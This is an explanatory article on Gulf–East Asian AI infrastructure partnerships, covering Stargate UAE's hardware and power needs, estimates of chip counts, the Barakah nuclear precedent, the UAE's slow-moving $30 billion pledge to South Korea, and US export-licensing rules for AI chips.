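# AI infrastructure partnerships between Gulf states and East Asian economies

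## What an AI data centre needs and who supplies it

Training and running large AI models takes buildings full of specialised computers, and few countries have everything they need to build and operate them. The Arab states of the Gulf have capital, energy and open land, while East Asian factories make most of the memory and processors. Governments and companies in both regions have therefore begun to build AI infrastructure together. South Korea had already worked with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the Barakah nuclear power plant, and in November 2025 it agreed to join Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to join UAE's Stargate AI infrastructure project*.

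Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. G42, a state-backed AI group in Abu Dhabi, is building it through its data-centre company Khazna, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. The cluster is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The cluster's first two buildings should run 200 megawatts of equipment.

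### What the buildings hold

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall. The partners chose Nvidia's GB300 rack for the first 200 megawatts, according to Gulf Today (2025). Lenovo, one of the companies that sell it, says each rack holds 72 accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models), 36 general-purpose processors and nine trays of switches. Copper links let the 72 accelerators work on one model as a single machine, and a slower InfiniBand or Ethernet network connects the racks. Nvidia's data-centre networking revenue rose 142% in the fiscal year to January 2026, compared with 59% for its data-centre computing products, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

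Each accelerator in the rack carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An accelerator can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor, where thousands of short connections carry data in parallel. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

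All this hardware gives off heat in a small space. A GB300 rack consumes about 135 kilowatts, while a rack in a data centre not used for AI commonly consumes about 10, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers outside. Some chillers evaporate water. Others blow air over refrigerated coils, which saves water but uses more electricity. Both methods have drawbacks in the Gulf, where summers are very hot and much of the fresh water comes from desalination plants.

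The electricity comes from the public grid, from power plants built for the site, or from both, with diesel generators as the usual backup. Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the whole 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. The owner has to find most of this before the site earns anything. Servers and networks, about two thirds of the cost, also age fastest, because Nvidia brings out a new generation of accelerators every year. Weaker borrowers struggle with such terms, and Nvidia has guaranteed $3.5 billion of land, power and building costs for young companies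 that might otherwise not get a site. The Gulf has several of the largest sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds that are well suited to this kind of spending because they can wait many years for a return.

### One accelerator from California to Abu Dhabi

Nvidia designs its accelerators in Santa Clara, California, but has no chip factory of its own. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund run by students at the University of Iowa, lists Nvidia's heavy reliance on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the main risks to the company. The United States government can close a market to Nvidia by requiring an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled item to a named place or buyer. It did so in April 2025 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed.

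SK hynix and Samsung make the memory chips in South Korea, stack them and send the stacks to Taiwan. The South Korean government could block these exports, though doing so would hurt two of the country's largest exporters. The United States may also be able to restrict them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

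In Taiwan, TSMC prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers, cuts out the chips and mounts each processor with its HBM stacks on a shared base. This last step is called advanced packaging, and a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished accelerators even when processors and memory are plentiful. Taiwan's government controls exports from the island. The Dutch and Japanese governments have influence earlier in the supply chain, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers depend on machines from both countries.

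Server makers then build the accelerators into trays and the trays into racks, and test the plumbing. Many of these firms have their headquarters in Taiwan, and Nvidia often sells to them rather than directly to the eventual users. Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in fiscal 2026 to end customers in the United States and Europe. An export authority therefore can't tell much about where a chip will run from its sale to a Taiwanese firm, and has to identify the final buyer. Assembly also adds countries to the route, and each can stop a shipment at its border. Nvidia is expanding its mostly Asian supply chain into the United States and Latin America. Under a February 2026 licence for small sales of the H200 chip to China, the United States deliberately added a stop by requiring the chips to pass an inspection on American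 soil first.

The last stage is commissioning, in which technicians in Abu Dhabi connect the racks to power, coolant and the network and test everything under load. The UAE can refuse customs clearance, a building permit or a grid connection. The American government can attach conditions to its licences that continue after delivery, and in 2025 the Commerce Department announced a working group with the UAE to hold the project to "robust U.S. security standards". The American government has less control once the racks are running. It can punish a breach and withhold the next shipment, spare parts or software support, but it would need Emirati cooperation to remove the machines.

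### Who has what

No Gulf state makes advanced processors or HBM, and none designs an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's. The states differ widely in what they can offer in return for this hardware.

| Economy | Has | Lacks, besides what is said above |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Large state funds, gas, nuclear and solar power, an experienced data-centre builder in Khazna | A large technical workforce of its own |
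| Saudi Arabia | Oil, gas, strong sunlight, far more land than its neighbours, the Public Investment Fund | Spare cash for every project that the fund has taken on |
| Qatar | Very large gas reserves, a large state fund | Territory and a sizeable home market |
| Kuwait | One of the oldest and largest state funds | Spare generating capacity in summer |
| Oman | Land, gas, ports outside the Strait of Hormuz | A fund on the scale of its neighbours' |
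| Bahrain | Early experience as a host of cloud computing | Land, surplus gas and a large fund |
| South Korea | HBM and other memory, batteries, reactor builders, grid equipment, designers of low-power AI chips | Domestic fuel, and an accelerator with Nvidia's reach |
| Taiwan | The leading chip factories, advanced packaging, server makers | Domestic fuel, and an HBM maker of its own |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials, gas turbines, SoftBank's capital | Domestic fuel, and a leading accelerator |
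| China | Abundant power, fast construction, server makers, its own accelerators | Free access to the best foreign chips and chipmaking machines |

East Asian companies look abroad because of energy. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. It calculated that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's power generation but only 2.5% of China's. South Korea and Taiwan have smaller power systems than Japan and, like Japan, import nearly all their fuel.

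South Korean officials offered to help the Abu Dhabi project with energy infrastructure and batteries, according to The National's *South Korea to work with the UAE on Stargate project*. These belong mostly to one third of a data centre's cost. Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) belongs to the other two thirds, and it reaches Abu Dhabi whether or not the two governments sign an agreement, because Nvidia buys it and ships it inside the accelerator. Even the storage drives in Lenovo's parts list for the GB300 rack are Samsung's. An agreement can bring more business to Korean builders and makers of power equipment, and perhaps more orders for Korean-designed chips, but HBM orders depend mainly on how many accelerators Nvidia is allowed to deliver.

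### From megawatts to chips

Developers announce sites in megawatts, while export licences count chips. One formula connects the two:

**number of accelerators = site power ÷ (power per accelerator × overhead for cooling and losses)**

The power per accelerator has to include its share of everything else in the rack. Lenovo gives 135 kilowatts for a GB300 rack in normal design conditions and up to 155 at peak, or 1.9 to 2.2 kilowatts for each of the 72 accelerators. Epoch AI multiplies rack power by 1.14 for switches and management computers outside the racks, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Its default for the second multiplier is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch lists the cooling system at Stargate UAE as unknown, so the multiplier there could be anywhere in that range.

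It is also unclear what "200 megawatts" refers to. If it means power for the computing equipment alone, only the factor of 1.14 applies. The 135-kilowatt figure then gives 200,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.875 × 1.14), or about 94,000 accelerators. If it means power for the whole site, the 200 megawatts must also cover cooling, so the number of accelerators is lower.

| Rack and meaning of "200 megawatts" | Kilowatts per rack | Overhead | Accelerators |
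|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, computing equipment only | 135–155 | 1.14 | 81,000–94,000 |
| GB300, whole site | 135–155 | 1.37–1.60 | 58,000–78,000 |
| Vera Rubin, computing equipment only | 227–240 | 1.14 | 53,000–56,000 |
| Vera Rubin, whole site | 227–240 | 1.37–1.60 | 38,000–46,000 |

Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next rack after the GB300, is already in full production. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the lower power figure, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the higher one. Supermicro sells the system in 5-megawatt blocks of 1,152 accelerators. Forty blocks would use 200 megawatts and hold about 46,000 accelerators, which agrees with the top of the whole-site range.

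The press figure of 100,000 chips for the first phase is somewhat high. It uses an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce of 140 kilowatts per rack, with nothing added for cooling or for equipment outside the racks. Because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* treats the 200 megawatts as power for computing equipment, the best range is probably 81,000 to 94,000 chips, if Khazna fills both buildings with GB300 racks. Those chips would need about 650,000 to 750,000 stacks of HBM, at eight per chip.

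SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. By the same formula, these chips would need between 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts of new capacity every year if installed in GB300 racks, so construction could limit the UAE's computing power as much as licences do.

Chip counts are a poor way to compare computing power across generations. A Vera Rubin rack holds as many accelerators as a GB300 rack, but each accelerator does much more work and the rack uses far more electricity. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE's electrical capacity to grow fivefold and its computing capacity eightfold between the first phase and the full gigawatt.

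### From announcement to operation

Reports of these partnerships often put very different kinds of numbers side by side. It helps to sort them into four stages.

1. **Announced value** is any sum or capacity that a government or company has made public as a plan. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) belongs here in spite of its signatures, because it usually creates no enforceable duty to spend or deliver.
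2. **Signed commitment** means a binding contract with named parties, an amount and a date, such as a purchase order, a loan or a power-supply agreement.
3. **Money spent** covers payments already made and the work they bought.
4. **Capacity in operation** is the number of megawatts at which installed accelerators can do work for users.

The Korean announcement of November 2025 shows how easily the stages are confused. The Korea Times reported an initial investment of more than 30 trillion won ($22 billion) in the Stargate project and, in the same sentence, a maximum capacity of 5 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's rate, $22 billion pays for less than 0.6 gigawatts, and 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. The reported investment and capacity, like the seven MoUs the two governments signed during the visit, are announced value.

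Outsiders can partly check the later stages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, with the company's announced milestones. Satellite images show roofs, cooling units and generators, which are good evidence of spending, but they can't show whether accelerators have been installed inside. Epoch AI found that the Ajman site was more than a year behind schedule.

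In Abu Dhabi, construction has finished on the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and commissioning is under way, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, while the UAE is revising its plans for the campus after Iranian attacks. The buildings are therefore between the third and fourth stages. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would cost about $7.6 billion fully equipped, or 4% of the cost of the announced 5 gigawatts.

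## 2009 to 2024: nuclear plants, technology funds and the $30 billion pledge

South Korea and the UAE agreed in 2009 to build the Barakah nuclear power plant, a very large project on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city. The plant is now operating, and officials in both countries still mention it when they propose something new. The UAE's 2023 pledge to invest $30 billion in South Korea has progressed much more slowly.

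### The Barakah contract

In December 2009 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), a state company in Abu Dhabi, hired the state-run Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors. KEPCO had never built a nuclear plant abroad, but it beat a French group and an American-Japanese group to the contract. The project was worth $20 billion, according to KED Global's *S.Korea, UAE sign economic partnership, reaffirm $30 bn investment* (2024). Hyundai and Samsung companies did the construction, and Doosan made the reactor vessels. The reactors can produce about 5.6 gigawatts, slightly more than the planned size of the UAE–US AI Campus, and they supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

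Abu Dhabi put up most of the money for Barakah. In a 2016 financing deal of about $24 billion, its government lent roughly $16 billion and the Export-Import Bank of Korea lent $2.5 billion. Most of the rest was equity from the two owners, ENEC with 82% of the project company and KEPCO with 18%. They hold the same shares in the company that operates the plant, so KEPCO earns money for as long as the reactors run and has a financial interest in how well they run.

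The project also needed American consent, because the Korean reactor is derived from an American design. Days before ENEC chose KEPCO, the UAE and the United States brought into force a nuclear cooperation agreement in which the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. The Gulf buyer and the Korean builder thus accepted lasting American conditions on a plant outside the United States, much as buyers of Nvidia's accelerators do now.

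ENEC had planned to start Barakah's first reactor in 2017, but it did not begin commercial operation until 2021. The fourth reactor followed in 2024, fifteen years after the contract award. KEPCO and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power also disputed about $1 billion in extra costs, and the subsidiary took the case to arbitration in London in 2025.

In the *Joint Statement between the Republic of Korea and the United Arab Emirates* (2024), published by South Korea's Office of the President, the two presidents cited the "mutual trust" from the Barakah nuclear plant as grounds for cooperation on further reactors, nuclear fuel and projects in third countries. In a follow-up declaration in November 2025, published by the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments promised to extend "the Barakah model" to the world market. The praise is fair in one respect, since the plant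 works. But Barakah had a single buyer, a chosen site, a binding contract and a well-funded lender, and few of the later agreements between the two countries have had all four.

### Gulf money in chips and start-ups

Abu Dhabi also entered the chip industry in 2009. The American chip designer AMD wanted to shed its expensive factories, so it moved them into a new company, GlobalFoundries, with an Abu Dhabi state investor as its partner. The investor initially put in $2.1 billion, of which $700 million went to AMD, and promised billions more. It then bought Chartered Semiconductor of Singapore and merged it into GlobalFoundries. By 2015 the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owned all of GlobalFoundries, and that year IBM paid the company $1.5 billion to take over IBM's loss-making chip business.

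GlobalFoundries eventually did reasonably well as an investment. It listed its shares in New York in October 2021 at a value of about $25 billion, and Mubadala still held around four fifths of them in 2024. But owning the company for more than a decade did not give Abu Dhabi a supply of advanced chips such as AI accelerators. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processors in 2018 because the cost was too high, which left TSMC and Samsung as the main manufacturers for outside customers. The company's factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and it never built the one planned for Abu Dhabi.

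Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi took a more passive approach with the first Vision Fund. Japan's SoftBank launched the fund in 2017 to buy stakes in technology companies and raised nearly $100 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund committed $45 billion and Mubadala committed $15 billion. Mubadala's representatives also gave the $15 billion figure at an event in Seoul, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ADIO organises Abu Dhabi investment Forum in South Korea* (2018). About $40 billion of the outside money went into preferred units with a fixed return of 7% a year. Once investors had paid in the full amount, the fund owed them about $2.8 billion a year whether or not its companies made money.

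The fund's results were uneven. In the year to March 2020 it lost about $18 billion, largely on the office-rental company WeWork and the taxi company Uber. It recovered much of this in 2021, when the Korean online retailer Coupang listed in New York, then lost money again as technology shares fell. By 2024 its total gain was roughly $20 billion on about $90 billion invested, a modest return for seven years of considerable risk. The fund had also sold its entire stake in Nvidia, nearly 5% of the company, in early 2019.

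Saudi and Emirati money reached South Korea through Coupang, but SoftBank, a Japanese manager, chose the company, and the governments did not have to negotiate. SoftBank kept its Gulf connections and is now a partner in Stargate UAE.

### The $30 billion pledge

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol visited the UAE in January 2023 and attended a ceremony for Barakah's third reactor. During the visit, the UAE announced that its sovereign wealth funds would invest $30 billion in "strategic sectors" in South Korea, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE, Korea issue Joint Statement marking state visit of ROK President* (2023). The joint statement does not set a deadline, list projects or divide the sum among the funds.

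At the 2018 event in Seoul, the Emirati ambassador had put the UAE's total investment in South Korea at $0.45 billion, about a third of what Koreans had invested in the UAE. The $30 billion pledge was more than 60 times as large, and roughly equal to what all foreign investors together pledged to South Korea in 2022. The three funds that Korean officials expected to take part could afford it. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Investment Corporation of Dubai managed $1.4 trillion between them, according to KED Global, so the pledge was about 2% of their assets.

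Mubadala and the state-owned Korea Development Bank signed an MoU creating the Korea Sovereign Investment Partnership, which was to coordinate all the Emirati investment (AGBI, *Abu Dhabi firms review 2bn investments in South Korea*). The Korean government added a committee of ministries and public investors under the finance minister, and a network of banks and companies centred on the development bank (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Government announces launch of Korea-UAE investment cooperation platform*, 2023).

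South Korea's finance ministry collected proposals for public projects, and its development bank collected those for private companies. Both sent them to a dedicated team at Mubadala, and the Emirati side chose among them. The Emirati funds could then buy shares directly or invest through a private equity fund. KED Global's *UAE state funds gear up for $30 bn S.Korean investment* reports that three Abu Dhabi funds met the battery maker LG Energy Solution, the vaccine maker SK Bioscience and the financial app company Viva Republica in Seoul in May 2023, and that the funds had apparently picked these companies themselves.

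That month the two sides agreed on six sectors: energy, information and communication technology, agricultural technology, biotechnology, aerospace and cultural content. AI was not listed as a separate sector.

### What the pledge has delivered

Official figures for the pledge have mostly counted possibilities.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $30 billion | The pledge |
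| May 2023 | About $2 billion | Potential investments that Abu Dhabi organisations had helped to identify |
| October 2023 | 30 proposals, with 20 more in preparation | Further Korean suggestions to the Emirati side |
| May 2024 | More than $6 billion | Opportunities that Emirati investors were "exploring" |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | The same pledge, with new priorities |

The May 2023 figure comes from a statement by Mubadala and the Korea Development Bank. Arab News' *Abu Dhabi identifies $2bn in investment opportunities in South Korea* reports that the statement did not identify the investments. Asia Economy's *Presidential Office* gives the count of proposals from a briefing by Yoon's economic secretary, Choi Sang-mok. The $6 billion appears in the presidents' joint statement of May 2024, sixteen months after the pledge. It was a fifth of the amount pledged, and no one had yet agreed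 to pay any of it.

In February 2026 Kang Hoon-sik, chief of staff to South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, returned from Abu Dhabi and announced that the two countries would restructure the $30 billion around defence, AI, nuclear power and culture. Details would follow in an MoU at the next summit, according to Asia Economy's *Kang Hoonshik*. Governments can't redirect money that funds have already spent, so Kang's account suggests that most of the $30 billion had still not been invested after three years. Some investments may have gone ahead without publicity. Zawya's *Mubadala eyes investment in South Korea's defence firm MNC Solution* describes a possible purchase through a Korean private equity fund, which might never appear in a government announcement.

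Some of the delay stems from how the two governments made the pledge. Lee reported in *Presidential Office* that two weeks after the announcement, the governments were still discussing sectors, targets, methods and duration. Emirati commitments to Britain and France had run for five or ten years, but Choi wanted the whole $30 billion in South Korea before Yoon's term was due to end in May 2027. That would have required about $7 billion a year from a group of investors whose total Korean holdings had recently been worth less than $500 million.

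The UAE had not accepted that timetable in the joint statement. In *Yoon urges private sector to use UAE's $30 bil. investment as stepping*, Nam (2023) reports that Yoon himself called the pledge a de facto agreement that the two sides could carry out whenever Korean companies came up with innovative proposals. This condition left the Emirati funds free to reject any proposal they didn't like, and South Korea bore the risk of having too few attractive ones. At Barakah, by contrast, ENEC had to pay a contractor to build the power plant it wanted.

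Politics was also an obstacle. The Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, postponed a visit planned for October 2023. Choi insisted that the working teams would carry on, and they probably did, but the next large figure came out only when the visit took place in May 2024. Yoon declared martial law that December and lost office in April 2025. The new government kept the $30 billion pledge but changed its purposes, so officials had to start matching money to projects again.

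The new purposes may also make the pledge harder to check. In 2023 the UAE promised to invest in South Korea, but the 2026 framework is also meant to finance Korean companies entering the Gulf and joint projects in other countries (AGBI, 2026). If that spending counts towards the $30 billion, the UAE could meet its pledge with much less money reaching South Korea. South Korea has also committed public money to the UAE, through $2 billion in financing from its export credit agency to Abu Dhabi's national oil company.

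The UAE's pledge to the United States offers a rough comparison. In May 2025 the UAE announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework for American investment and procurement. A year later the US-UAE Business Council counted more than $100 billion in announced deals, according to Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge*. That is about 7% of the total in a tenth of the time, a little behind an even pace. The council promotes business between the two countries, and its count includes trade and deals that companies have only announced. Still, announced deals are further along than opportunities under review.

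In September 2026 President Lee met Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the UAE's envoy for relations with South Korea and chief executive of Mubadala. Lee asked for "concrete achievements" that people in both countries could feel, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee meets UAE official to discuss continued cooperation* (2026). He probably would not have needed to ask if the 2023 pledge had gone to plan. The pledge's first three years suggest that a headline pledge of this type is best read as permission to start looking for deals, and that treating it as a spending forecast will probably give a figure that is far too high.

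### The early forums and the trade agreement

While the large sums moved slowly, the two governments kept organising smaller meetings, such as investment forums. The Abu Dhabi Investment Office held one in Seoul in May 2018 for more than 150 Korean businesspeople and investors. It wanted Koreans to invest in Abu Dhabi industries ranging from tourism to food. At the end of 2017, Korean investors held shares worth only 160 million dirhams ($44 million) on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange.

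The next large forum in Seoul came in May 2024, during Sheikh Mohamed's visit. Emirati and Korean ministries organised it jointly, and more than 250 people attended sessions on clean energy, telecommunications and trade, according to Aletihad's *UAE-Korea Business and Investment Forum in Seoul strengthens bilateral trade, investment ties* (2024). The only signing Aletihad reported was an MoU between TECOM, which runs business parks in Dubai, and the Korean company Meditox. The summit the next day produced 19 business deals, MoUs and letters of intent. Under one letter, Korean shipyards would build at least six gas carriers worth $1.5 billion for Abu Dhabi's oil company. Buyers and sellers who already knew what they wanted seem to have made more progress than people who came to look for opportunities.

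At the same summit, the two countries signed a comprehensive economic partnership agreement, South Korea's first with an Arab state. It removes tariffs on more than 90% of traded goods, according to EnterpriseAM. Middle East AI News' *Seoul targets $35 billion in UAE AI, defence deals* reported that officials expected it to take effect by the end of 2025. The tariff cuts matter little for AI hardware because both countries had already dropped duties on chips and computers under a World Trade Organization agreement. Korean makers of batteries and grid equipment have more to gain, though the usual Gulf tariff on such goods is only 5%.

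The UAE's Ministry of Investment, one of the organisers in 2024, returned to Seoul in May 2026 for a forum on AI and semiconductors (Aletihad, *Ministry of Investment participates in Korea-UAE AI, semiconductor investment forum*, 2026). By then American export licences had become the main limit on how many advanced chips the Gulf could buy.

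## 2022 to 2025: US chip licensing and the first large Gulf campuses

The first American controls on AI chips applied to China but not the Gulf states. About a year later, all six Gulf states needed an American licence to buy Nvidia's best accelerators, and by 2025 American and Emirati officials were negotiating over hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Licensing has given the American government influence over whose equipment Gulf data centres use, who operates them and where Gulf funds invest.

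### From China to the Gulf

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in October 2022. The rule defined two new classes of goods, chips above a set performance and computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and officials would refuse most applications. BIS gave mainly military reasons, writing that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up military decisions. It also objected to China's use of AI to track its citizens.

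Because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, BIS also added two foreign direct product rules to reach chips made outside the United States.

A trader in a third country could still buy the chips freely and send them on to China, and a Chinese company could buy them through a foreign subsidiary. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries that the American government had already listed over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. BIS said it did this because chips might be diverted to China. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, lists about 45 places covered by the wider rule, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Gulf states were included because they were on the missile technology list, which had nothing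 to do with AI. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were in none of the three groups, so their companies could still buy the chips without a licence.

American officials would normally approve a sale to a Gulf buyer, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. But this presumption of approval did not include a deadline or a guaranteed quantity, and a company needs both to plan a data centre. Officials also remained free to ask about a buyer's other business, and among Gulf buyers they were most concerned about G42.

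### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company had Chinese investments and used hardware from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and AI chips. American officials feared that Chinese companies could get American technology through G42.

In 2023, G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to scale back its presence in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Late that year, it announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology companies, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

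Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Financial Times reported that the investment had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei's hardware from its AI systems. The White House later explained that it approved of the investment because the deal pushed Huawei out, as Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*.

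The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in close consultation with the two governments. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and wrote that both companies would comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, but gave these duties only in general terms. In practice, the strongest sanction was probably the Commerce Department's power to refuse later licences.

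The only public evidence that G42 removed all of its Huawei equipment is the company's own announcement and press accounts of the negotiations. No inspection has been published. The Biden administration still licensed chips for Microsoft's own use in the UAE, though G42 had to wait longer for its own. By November 2025, Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia accelerators there under those licences, according to Fortune (2025).

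### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration replaced the country lists with the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Harithas (2025), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it perhaps "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". The rule exempted some countries and capped exports to most of the others.

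AGORA's copy of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists 18 foreign destinations, including South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips without a cap for use in those places. China and other countries under arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. The National (2025) reported that the Gulf states were in the large middle group, along with Switzerland, India and Israel.

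Each country in the middle group could import a total of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) between 2025 and 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

**1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip**

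**790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips**

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure of 50,000. A government could double its allocation by aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. But a fixed amount of TPP covers fewer chips as chips get faster. A GB300, the accelerator in the racks for Stargate UAE, has between 40,000 and 60,000 TPP depending on the number format, so the basic allocation would have covered only about 13,000 to 20,000 GB300s.

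Several kinds of purchase did not count towards the cap, so a country could import more chips than the cap suggested. Buyers could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. A company from an exempt country, such as Microsoft or a South Korean cloud provider, could apply to become a "universal validated end user" and put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in a country such as the UAE. A Gulf company could apply for national status, which allowed up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

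Applicants had to meet strict standards for ownership, staff, supply chains and computer security. The security standards included FedRAMP High, a demanding American standard for cloud services that hold government data, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have allowed large data centres in the Gulf if BIS had vetted their owners.

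On 13 May 2025, two days before the caps were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody ever had to comply with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to a second tier. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that officials had orders not to enforce the rule, but that the department had only initiated the rescission and had yet to issue the formal notice or a replacement.

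| Period | Gulf states | South Korea, Japan and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| From November 2023 | Licence needed, approval presumed | No licence needed |
| AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, never enforced | Licence needed, with a cap of about 50,000 H100s per country and exceptions for vetted companies | Exemption from licensing, no cap |
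| After May 2025 | Licence needed, as in 2023 | No licence needed |

After the rescission, the Gulf states still needed licences under the 2023 rule, but they had lost a published procedure for companies to qualify for a known number of chips. Large sales again depended on case-by-case decisions, which the two governments could make part of a wider bargain.

### The bargain of May 2025

Two days after the rescission, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce described a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent the technology from being diverted. The two governments would tighten checks on customers, and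 they reserved the computers for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

The announcement did not say how many chips the UAE could import. The best-known figures come from a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025), based on two unnamed sources who described a preliminary agreement that could still change:

- The UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030.
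- G42 would receive 20% of them, or 100,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that wanted to build in the UAE.
- For every data centre that G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States.
- A working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip and what security measures to require.

SemiAnalysis described the half million chips as a guaranteed quota, which was too strong for a draft that depended on later licences.

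The reports also gave different impressions of how far the agreement went beyond the Biden rule. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) put G42's share over the life of the agreement at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, which is 20 to 30 times the basic national cap of 50,000. Reuters' sources said the agreement would triple or quadruple the computing power available to the UAE under the Biden rule. The two claims are consistent if Reuters' sources were counting from the 320,000 chips that a vetted national company could have bought. The smaller multiple is the fairer comparison for G42, though the company would first have had to pass the vetting.

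Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that the full 5-gigawatt campus could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then, according to The National (2025). That is 2 kilowatts per chip. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need five years to fill the site.

American officials wanted investment in return. Fortune linked the UAE's access to chips to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, more than two and a half times the country's annual output of about $540 billion. The UAE ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, likewise wrote of "dual investments" in both countries. The Abu Dhabi half begins with 200 megawatts in 2026, according to his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

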